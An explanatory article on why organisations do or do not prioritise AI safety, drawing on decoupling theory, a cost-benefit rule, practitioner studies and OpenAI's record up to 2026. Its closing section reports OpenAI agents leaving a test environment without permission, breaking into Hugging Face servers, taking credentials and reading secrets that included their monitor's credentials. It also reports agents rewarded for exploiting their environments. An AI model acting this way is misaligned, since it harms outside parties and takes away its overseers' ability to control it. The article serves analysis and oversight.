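# How organisations come to treat AI safety as a priority

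## What it means for an organisation to make AI safety a priority

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or behaviour their makers did not intend. Much of it depends on organisations' decisions. Companies choose how long to test a model before releasing it, governments choose whether to pay for inspectors and what powers to give them, and universities choose which research to reward. These organisations also have other aims, such as revenue, economic growth or publications, and safety work takes staff, money and time away from them. The choices of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are especially important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small number of models now underpin products in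 healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to all of them.

An organisation makes safety an internal priority when it gives safety staff, money and authority, and when it sometimes chooses safety over speed or profit. The second is the harder test, since almost any organisation will favour safety when it doesn't have to give up either.

### AI safety and responsible AI

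Researchers define AI safety differently. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly, as preventing unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. A company that stops its model from helping a user build a weapon is doing safety work only under the wider definition. That definition fits company practice better because developers manage both kinds of risk. They test models for dangerous capabilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse after release.

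Responsible AI is a broader corporate label that covers the fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI products as well as their safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies with a similarly broad scope. The label covers work by two research communities that rarely talk to each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Racial disparity and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) were characteristic of the safety papers. Both groups worked on models that nobody can explain, flawed benchmarks, secrecy about training data,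 malicious use and weak governance.

Despite this overlap, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging substantively with the other field. A language model did the scoring, and its initial agreement with the two researchers was fairly weak, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. A company can therefore run a large responsible AI department and still do little about catastrophic misuse, or the reverse, so anyone judging its priorities needs to know what the department works on.

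### Five observable signs

Statements of concern are easy to make, so what an organisation spends, gives up or allows others to see is better evidence of its priorities. Five signs are useful: budget and staff, authority to stop a project, releases delayed or cancelled, access for outsiders, and protection for people who raise concerns. Several have counterparts in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission notes that the Code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

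Budget and staff for safety are the most basic signs that an organisation treats it as a priority. The Code requires companies to give their risk managers people, money, information and computing power, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Computing power belongs on that list because safety tests on a large model need the same chips that product teams want to use. A count of safety staff can mislead, though, if it includes people who spend most of their time improving the product.

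A well-funded safety team may still have no authority to stop a project. That depends on who signs off a release, whether the head of safety can refuse, and who can overrule that refusal. Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues found that these frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define the thresholds and what action follows. The EU Code sets a firmer condition. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider should release a model only when all systemic risks (in the Act's sense, risks specific to the most capable models) are at acceptable levels.

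Delayed or cancelled releases are stronger evidence that a company prioritises safety, because they lose the company money. They are also easy to misread, since products run late for ordinary reasons and a company may prefer to attribute a delay to caution when the model is unfinished. It helps to know what reason the company gave at the time, what it changed during the delay, and whether it kept using the model internally.

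Access for outsiders matters because so much of the evidence sits inside the companies. Developers know what data they used, which problems arose in training and how a model did in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Several kinds of outsider may want to look:

- An independent evaluator tests a developer's models or safety practices, usually with access the developer grants.
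- An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company over a long period, with access to internal models, records and staff.
- An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks.
- A watchdog is any outside body that checks an organisation's conduct and reports on it, with or without its consent.

When an organisation announces that it gives outside evaluators access to its models, the terms of that access are better evidence of its priorities than the announcement. An evaluator who gets a week with a finished model and needs permission to publish can find out and report much less than one who sees the model during training and can publish freely.

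Protection for people who raise concerns covers both internal dissent and whistleblowing, in which a member of an organisation discloses illegal or unethical activity to authorities or the public. CSET explains that under the Code, companies should regularly remind employees of their whistleblower policy and allow them to challenge decisions. What happened to the last few people who used the policy, and the terms employees must sign when they leave, are better evidence of protection than the written policy itself.

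### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that many of an organisation's departments, rules and programmes exist because society expects them, whereas most earlier theorists assumed that organisations have them to help coordinate the work. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted as proper whether or not they improve results. An organisation that meets them gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival. In one of their examples, organisations added safety programmes to their structure once laws, unions and public opinion had turned safety into a recognised profession with standard programmes.

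The expected structure is hard to apply to the actual work because general rules fit particular cases badly and following them costs money. If managers enforced every rule and measured every result, they would create a public record of failure. Many organisations therefore keep the structure visible, let staff sort out the work informally, and inspect as little as they can.

Patients trust a hospital, for example, because it has licensed doctors, proper departments and accepted procedures. But in Meyer and Rowan's words, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", and the hospitals they described tried to ignore information on cure rates, which would show whether the treatment worked.

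Meyer and Rowan's paper is a theoretical argument with illustrations, so it cannot show how often organisations decouple policy from practice. They expected the two to be closely linked where outsiders can easily judge the output, and loosely linked where outsiders cannot. Customers and governments can inspect each car that a manufacturer sells, but they can't inspect the safety of an AI model in the same way, since even specialists lack reliable tests. This suggests that the links will be looser in AI safety, as in hospitals, than in car manufacturing. Meyer and Rowan also predicted that decoupled organisations will try to minimise inspection, so the access an organisation gives outsiders is an especially informative sign of whether its practice matches its policy.

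None of this requires bad faith. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence staff show in their organisation is "in no way fraudulent", and that people often work hard behind the scenes to make things function. Later writing on AI uses a harsher term, "ethics washing", for principles that serve mainly as publicity. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) treats publishing principles as harmless in itself and faults organisations for failing to turn them into regular practice. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to support a claim about the industry, but a policy is unlikely to shape a product if its manager doesn't know that the team behind the policy exists.

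### Three barriers and a decision rule

Three barriers keep safety low among an organisation's aims: too little expertise, incentives that reward speed, and weak pressure from outside. A simple decision rule shows how they work together. It is an illustration, and companies do not literally decide this way. Suppose that an organisation does a piece of safety work if

s × Δp × L + R > C

Here L is the size of a possible harm in money, and Δp is how much the work lowers the chance of that harm. The organisation would bear only a share s of the loss. R is any reward for doing the work, or any penalty avoided, and C is the cost of the work, including the cost of delay.

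Suppose $50 million of safety work would lower the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. The expected benefit to society is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the work is clearly worth doing. But a firm that would bear only 20% of the loss gains just $20 million from it. With no reward or penalty to change that, the firm skips the work because it would spend more than it gains.

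| Case | What changes | Firm's benefit | Firm's cost | Does the firm do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| More skilled safety team | Δp rises to 3 points | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Rival close behind | C rises to $90 million | $20 million | $90 million | No |
| Stronger liability | s rises to 60% | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |
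| Fine for skipping the work | R rises to $40 million | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |

Skilled people achieve a larger Δp, the reduction in risk, for the same money, and they can also estimate its size. Estimating it is a serious problem at present. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how models behave in use, and that computer scientists cannot give the kind of quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. Managers then have to weigh a known cost against an uncertain benefit. If they guess that the work lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point when the true figure is one point, the benefit to society appears to be only $10 million, and even a firm that would bear the whole loss decides against it. Stronger liability can't correct that mistake, but more training might. Deng and colleagues found that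 practitioners often still lack that training.

Competition can raise C. In the starting case, the $50 million might consist of $10 million for staff and computing plus two months of delay at $20 million a month. If a close rival would take more of the firm's customers during the delay, the monthly loss could double, bringing C to the $90 million in the table. The firm's cost is then a poor guide to society's cost, because much of the lost revenue goes to the rival. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off between testing for longer and losing market share to less cautious competitors. Their glossary calls the result a "race to the bottom", in which competitors cut precautions step by step to gain an advantage. Countries can do the same if each fears that safety rules will slow its own industry while others go ahead without them. A rule that binds every competitor lowers C, since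 no firm then loses customers by waiting.

Outside pressure affects s and R. Courts can raise s by making a company pay for the harm it causes to others. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* set out a well-known American test for when they should. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) recounts that Judge Learned Hand made liability depend on whether the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, times the loss, L. The firm in the example would be liable under this test, because the precaution's $50 million cost is less than the $100 million expected loss. A firm that expected to pay the full loss would have taken the precaution.

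In practice s stays low for several reasons. Many of the people AI harms, such as the victims of fake sexual images, are third parties with no contract with the developer. Harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that deployed it and the user. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can cope. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, a limit that lawyers call the judgment-proof problem and that Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School covers in his survey of accident liability. A firm with $2 billion in assets can pay at most 20% of a $10 billion harm, however strict the courts are. Under the Hand test, a firm that has taken every precaution worth its cost owes nothing for the harm that remains. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of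 Reasonable Risks* proposes a different regime for harm to third parties, which takes into account how far each side caused it.

Where liability falls short, R has to make up the difference through fines, lost contracts or damage to reputation. Governments have been reluctant to raise R. An essay in Just Security, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argued that most states worried more about regulating too much than too little because they feared driving innovation elsewhere. It concluded that those with the most leverage over AI had the least interest in regulating it. The EU has since passed the Act, but the fear of losing an industry to another country still gives governments a reason to keep penalties low.

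Outside pressure can also lead to decoupling, where a company adopts a safety policy but doesn't do the work it describes. Suppose regulators and customers can see only whether a company has a written policy, and the $40 million penalty falls on companies without one. A company could write a policy, which might cost $1 million, and escape the penalty while still skipping the $50 million of safety work. The effect of outside pressure therefore depends heavily on what outsiders can check.

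### What the rule leaves out

Organisations usually repeat what they did last time rather than weigh the pros and cons of each decision afresh. An engineer who is used to reporting strange test results will report the next one without asking whether it is worthwhile. In a company where nobody reports them, such results may never reach the people who could act on them. Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people report, discuss and act on dangers. Older industries such as nuclear power and chemicals have deliberately tried to build it.

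The rule also assumes that everyone in an organisation has the same interests. A product manager whose bonus depends on a launch date loses money if the launch is delayed but suffers almost none of the harm if the product is unsafe, however those losses compare for the company as a whole. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* describes the inertia and unclear mandates that staff face when performance metrics leave out ethics. Internal politics can also favour safety. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), when nobody is accountable for turning principles into results, individual employees may have much discretion over what a policy means in practice. A determined employee can use that discretion to get more safety work done than senior managers had planned.

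Some founders, officials and researchers also act from sincere conviction, and would fund safety work even when the calculation doesn't justify it. Counting their satisfaction as part of R would make the rule fit any behaviour, so it would explain none. Conviction also doesn't always lead to caution. A founder who believes that rivals are more reckless may decide that the safest course is to develop the technology first.

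## What studies of practitioners found inside companies

People who work in companies can provide some of the evidence on whether those companies behave as the decision rule predicts. Deng and colleagues read all 161 peer-reviewed studies they found from 2018 to August 2025 in which researchers had gathered evidence from industry practitioners. The number of these studies grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

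Researchers held interviews in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 people per study. They used surveys in 28 papers and workshops in 26. Only three research teams observed and questioned practitioners as they worked, and only two papers included a controlled experiment. The literature therefore offers good evidence of what staff experience but weak evidence of what causes companies to change, because almost none of the studies compared a team that tried something new with a similar team that didn't. Staff also have their own reasons for describing their employers kindly or harshly.

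Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. The samples are mostly Western. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but they count only nine papers with participants from Asia.

A bigger limitation here is that researchers most often studied fairness testing, explaining a model's outputs and keeping documentation, usually for older predictive models and not for generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they suspect that the pace and the stakes create different problems. Research on how a bank checks its lending model for bias can show how deadlines and staffing affect such work, but not whether a frontier developer would hold back a model that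 might help someone build a weapon.

### Volunteers and scandals in 2019

In late 2019 companies mostly acted after bad publicity, or to avoid it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations. The interviewees' work on responsible AI directly affected products. They were recruited through contacts and referrals, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. Eleven did the work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

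Many participants said the subject was close to taboo in their organisations. One said that colleagues responded to a new problem by asking whose job it was. Another said that many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. Fear of the press got attention more reliably, and some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use. Those volunteers gave their own time to protect their employers, and some risked their careers. By the time Rakova and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2020, some interviewees had left their organisations.

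### More awareness and more formal jobs

Awareness and staffing look better in later studies. In papers from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until researchers asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Deng and colleagues found that in more recent papers, even staff who had no responsible AI duties could explain why responsible AI mattered. Companies had also created jobs for ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers dedicated to responsible AI.

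Fairness testing, which checks whether a system gives systematically worse results for some groups, has become more established at some companies. In the early studies, developers often came across bias by chance. Some employers told developers to respond to public disasters, and ideally avoid them, instead of looking for harmful bias. From 2023 onwards, several research teams found companies with established test procedures, and some product teams now look for bias in their data while they are still defining the problem. A few companies include documentation in their performance targets, which gives staff recognition that the volunteers of 2019 lacked.

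One weakness of comparisons like this is that the later researchers usually spoke to different people. Once companies have created responsible AI jobs, researchers can recruit the people who hold them, who will know more about the subject. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) offers better evidence. It draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and another 43 in 2023, and Deng and colleagues report that 26 practitioners took part in both rounds. These practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, whether or not they had much experience of responsible AI work.

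Events outside the companies might explain that result, since ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and made AI a subject of public argument. A change in respondents can't explain it. Developers can also be more aware and still not know what to do. Vaast was studying what she calls moral ambivalence, the difficulty of deciding when reasonable arguments support opposite courses of action.

People may also know about a risk and still do nothing about it. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched them complete coding tasks with an AI assistant. None of the engineers asked for secure code in their first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant weakness. The sample is small, and ordinary software security is only adjacent to AI safety. Still, interviews alone would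 not have revealed that the engineers didn't use what they knew, and most of the studies in the Deng review relied on interviews alone.

### Missing expertise

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, lack the knowledge or training to do it well. The gaps are often basic. Researchers repeatedly found that people who wanted to use fairness software didn't understand how its measures differed. Disparate impact compares how often a model selects people from each group, while equal opportunity compares how often it selects the qualified people in each group. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose that a company uses a model to choose job applicants for interview, and that everyone the model picks is qualified:

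| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Applicants the model picks | 40 | 20 |
| Share of all applicants picked | 40% | 20% |
| Share of qualified applicants picked | 80% | 80% |

The model looks unfair when judged by disparate impact, because it picks people from group B half as often, but fair when judged by equal opportunity. Deciding which measure suits the case requires understanding both the mathematics and why fewer people in group B count as qualified. A 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, included in the review by Deng and colleagues, found many practitioners who ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked.

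Some practitioners made the simpler mistake of deleting the column that recorded a person's sex and assuming that this dealt with the bias, although other columns, such as job history, can carry much of the same information. Data scientists in another study trusted charts meant to explain a model's behaviour, and used them to explain away results that should have worried them.

The gaps also make it hard for colleagues to work together. Engineers struggled to explain fairness test results to managers and lawyers, and staff with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggled to turn a policy into tasks for engineers. In more than 100 papers, researchers found that the available tools and guidelines were often too general for the product or the stage of development. Generative AI has made it harder for practitioners to define a fair output, because a chatbot can produce almost any text and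 it is often unclear which groups its answers affect.

Many of the papers recommend university courses and company training. Madaio and colleagues (2024) place more emphasis on mentors and peer communities, from which practitioners already learn much of this material on the job. Neither approach helps much unless staff have time to apply what they learn.

### How the work loses to product work

Organisations often don't treat AI safety as a priority. More than 120 papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing products. That count reflects how often researchers report the problem, not how many companies have it. The papers are fairly consistent about how it happens.

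Managers assign engineers and data scientists to the main model first, and even senior people with responsible AI duties often use their new posts for product development. This leaves teams short of designers, policy specialists and user researchers, and people in those jobs may not keep them for long. The product team sets the launch date and the budget, so whoever checks for bias or privacy problems has to work in the time that remains. Participants in two of the studies said they could therefore do only superficial checks.

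When a check finds a problem, fixing it may cost money or delay the launch, and staff then meet resistance from leaders. Some staff burn out from doing this work on top of their formal jobs. Others see how few resources it gets and choose a different project. Those who stay fear that their reviews will become box-ticking, and researchers found documentation that staff produced only to satisfy a requirement. A hurried review is also likely to find little, which may persuade managers that there was little to find and that the next review needs no more time. This effect on managers is an inference, but it would help explain why practitioners were making much the same complaint in 2025 as in 2019.

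For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 self-described advocates of responsible AI in the United States and Canada, nearly all of them at large technology companies. Sixteen worked at the same company as two of the researchers, who both list Microsoft as their affiliation. That probably made the interviews franker, but it also means that one employer dominates the sample. The six advocates from other organisations described very similar problems.

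Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six more trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised the subject when it came up in their ordinary work. This seems to conflict with the evidence that companies have turned advocacy into formal jobs, although a study that recruits advocates will tend to attract people without an official role. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* calls people in this position, who have to build support for the work as well as do it, "ethics entrepreneurs".

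Many of the obstacles were social. Product teams saw the advocates as people who would block a launch, so the advocates learned to begin by reassuring them and sometimes avoided the words "responsible AI". One talked about good design for users instead. Another asked the team to imagine what might go wrong over the next year, because the usual terms had turned people against the exercise before it began. To get resources, one advocate showed executives a table of 50 rows, all marked red to show that the company was at the earliest stage, and then told them how many people and how much time they would need to improve.

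The work wore these practitioners down. Several took each refusal personally because they cared about the subject, and some doubted they could continue. One said leaders claimed to love responsible AI but left it out of the company's formal objectives. Another had stopped spending much effort on colleagues who didn't care. That is a sensible way to save energy, but it probably means the teams that most need persuading hear least from advocates.

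Startups do worse than large companies, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the pressure to survive, fast development and the lack of a dedicated team. Crockett and colleagues (2021), one of the studies they cite, found that people in small firms recognised the value of testing for bias but had little capacity to do it. For example, a startup with $6 million in the bank that spends $500,000 a month has a year to find customers or new investors. Two months of extra testing would use up a sixth of that time, whereas a large company could pay for the same delay out of its profits. A startup also has fewer products over which to spread the cost of a specialist, and less money to lose if its product harms someone.

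Executives describe the obstacles differently. In April 2024 the consultancy PwC surveyed 1,001 US executives, as reported in Tech Brew's *Companies are lagging on responsible AI safeguards, PwC report finds*. The most common reason for not investing in responsible AI was that it is hard to quantify how much it reduces risk (29%). Another 15% said that it wasn't a budget priority, and 15% that leaders were unclear about its value. Although 58% had made a preliminary assessment of their AI risks, only about one in ten had fully put in place the 11 measures that PwC considers essential. The true share may be lower, since PwC's head of responsible AI told Tech Brew that companies tend to overestimate their progress, partly by assuming that a cybersecurity or privacy programme also covers AI. PwC advises companies on responsible AI, so it has an interest in finding them unprepared, and its 2024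 results may be out of date.

Executives and practitioners do agree about measurement. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said the lack of suitable measures was one of their biggest challenges, because they couldn't show what their work had achieved. A safety team would have to count harms that never happened, which is harder than counting the customers a new feature brought in. Some advocates dealt with this by reporting a long-term fall in an unwanted result. Others found that the demand for numbers ruled out useful work. One advocate's boss, for example, wanted to know how much carbon a research proposal would remove.

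### The arguments that persuade leaders

Practitioners and researchers in the review proposed four ways to win support from leaders: making the work easier, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, and citing regulation. In the decision rule, making the work easier lowers its cost, C, while the other three raise the reward for doing it, R.

Software can reduce the effort if it explains what each metric measures and fits the steps a team already follows. Academic tools often do neither, because researchers tend to test them away from real projects. The advocates whom Duran and colleagues interviewed provided this help themselves. One would spend an afternoon writing a page of advice for a particular team, because sending people to the company-wide guidance only led to more questions. Another told a product team that its decision not to run AI on confidential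 emails was already a safeguard, which made the rest of the work seem less like an extra burden.

Many practitioners argued that responsible products are more profitable in the long term because they keep customers' trust, protect the brand and reduce legal risk. Some retold their own company's past embarrassments so that teams would not repeat them. But a company that does this work to protect its image has little reason to do more than its image requires. Metcalf and Moss (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024), two of the studies that Deng and colleagues discuss, described organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did not address the underlying harms, a clear case of decoupling. Hadley and colleagues (2024) found companies that followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Practitioners in many of the studies also worried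 about this. Some researchers therefore want staff to have a way to raise concerns outside the company, although it is unclear who would support the people who use it.

Customer demand is a more immediate financial argument, because a sale may depend on it. In two recent studies, work on explaining models gained support once teams could show that customers were asking for it. One advocate advised finding out who usually brings a leader customer feedback, then having that person present the responsible AI concerns. But when another advocate told an executive that customers cared about the issue, the executive took the presentation as a claim that the company's technology was racist. Customer demand also covers only the harms that customers notice. A bank that buys a lending model will want to explain its decisions to borrowers, but few buyers have a reason to ask whether a model could help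 a stranger attack someone else.

Regulation has the widest reach of the four because it can cover harms to people who never buy the product. Practitioners use it to present responsible AI as a condition of doing business, which works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Deng and colleagues report that even the prospect of a law often led companies to write policies and create jobs. A company's own rules can have a similar effect. An advocate in the study by Duran and colleagues described a review committee that stopped products from shipping if they fell short of its minimum standard. Such a committee has authority that most advocates lack, but formal review boards remain rare and often have no clear power over development.

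These findings all come from what practitioners say has worked. With so few controlled experiments, it is hard to tell how much money or staff any of the arguments brings in, or whether leaders who accepted them would have acted anyway.

Regulation can also lead companies to produce paperwork instead of doing safety work. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law. Firms responded to that law by expanding their personnel departments and procedures, and courts could treat the procedures as evidence of good faith even when the firms' practices had not changed. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should ask companies to justify their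 trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found, which is harder to do with paperwork alone.

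## OpenAI from the Superalignment team to the pauses of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is one of the frontier developers that Deng and colleagues wanted researchers to study from the inside. For now, most of the evidence about its priorities comes from its own publications, former staff and journalists. The company chooses what to publish, and people who resign in protest may judge it more harshly than those who stay. But the record runs from 2023 to late 2026 and includes some expensive decisions, so researchers can compare OpenAI's promises with its later actions.

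### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team was less firm than it looked. It covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Transformer's May 2024 article *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes it as 20% of the company's total computing power, which could be far more. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and 400 units two years later, the promise would cover 20 units, whereas a fifth of the later total would be 80. Because the promise ran over four years, OpenAI could also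 give the team very little in the first year without clearly breaking the promise.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained that his team had been "struggling for compute". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a report in Fortune that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. Neither account gives the amount it did receive.

Leike also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. Practitioners elsewhere made similar complaints about responsible AI work, but Leike led his team with a company co-founder, and OpenAI had publicly promised to support it.

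OpenAI closed the team that same month, less than a year after announcing it, and said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its other work. One argument for this is that safety researchers who sit with the people building a model may hear about problems earlier. But closing the team also removed the only safety budget with a stated size. Once the researchers had joined other groups, outsiders could not tell how much computing power their work received.

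By Transformer's count, Sutskever and Leike were two of eight people known for their concern about AI safety who left OpenAI within a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the others over alleged leaks. Of ten people who had done substantive work on a Superalignment grants programme announced in December 2023, only three were still at the company in May 2024.

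### Who could stop a project

In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. According to later reporting, board members believed that he had misled them, so the dispute was more about his honesty than about any particular safety decision. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last when almost the entire workforce opposed it.

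Decisions about individual models involved a separate Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 and became what he called an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change at the time.

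Other senior people left in the same period. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024. He said one of his reasons was the limits on what he could publish. OpenAI then disbanded his team and moved its work to other departments.

OpenAI's spokesperson presented the new arrangement after the change of leader as an improvement. A committee of staff called the Safety Advisory Group took over all governance, and its chair would serve for one year to keep bringing in fresh perspectives. Several teams shared the remaining preparedness work. But dividing the work this way makes responsibility hard to trace, even for staff. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

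Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. No safety official can therefore block a release alone. That committee had, however, become more independent of management, because Altman had left it in 2024 and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair.

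The framework also defines two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, OpenAI does not release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it has to reduce them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The rule for the Critical level became important in August 2026.

Several events around the time of the revision suggested that OpenAI still put speed first. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, a description OpenAI called unfair. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Deep Research, a research tool that OpenAI did describe as a frontier model, had gone on sale weeks before its safety report appeared. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was happy overall to see the framework updated, but pointed out that OpenAI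 had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained for risky fields such as bioengineering.

### What departing staff could say

When Kokotajlo left, he said that he had given up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it in future. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee's silence meant approval.

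These terms made speaking up very expensive. Someone with $2 million in earned equity might have had to risk all of it to publish one warning, while most of the benefit would have gone to the public. The decision rule describes the same problem for companies.

After the Vox report, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. The company removed the terms and released most former staff from their promise. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, people who took it seriously had a strong reason to keep quiet.

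OpenAI withdrew the terms voluntarily, so staff still depended on its goodwill. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, has given some of them legal protection. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting certain dangers, or use a contract to stop them. The protection has several conditions:

- The employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
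- The report must go to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

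Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The Act does not protect people who criticise their employer in public, the kind of criticism the exit agreements had tried to prevent. These rules also do not cover a product engineer with no safety duties, however serious the problem they discover.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

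### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code and covers risk assessment for cyberattacks, among other dangers. At about the same time, an internal team noticed that some of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were reaching the internet from a test environment without permission, and OpenAI let the testing continue.

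A second warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents on the company's network. As Sabin reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), the on-call staff investigated and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The agents also got into OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

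The company therefore had the expertise and a working tool to detect the problem, but it lacked a reliable way to turn a warning into a decision to stop. One team had seen agents reach the internet in May, and the on-call staff had to judge the alert in June. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, adds that the leaders who handled an outage in July did not know its significance. In a good safety culture, the May observation would have reached everyone who later had to make a decision about the agents.

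OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. The company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but said this was clear only in hindsight. This defence is partly reasonable, since people reviewing past alerts already know which one mattered. It is less convincing for May, when staff had watched agents cross a boundary that was supposed to hold.

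The report also described training runs in which agents had received rewards after exploiting their environment to complete a task, which can teach them to exploit it again. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

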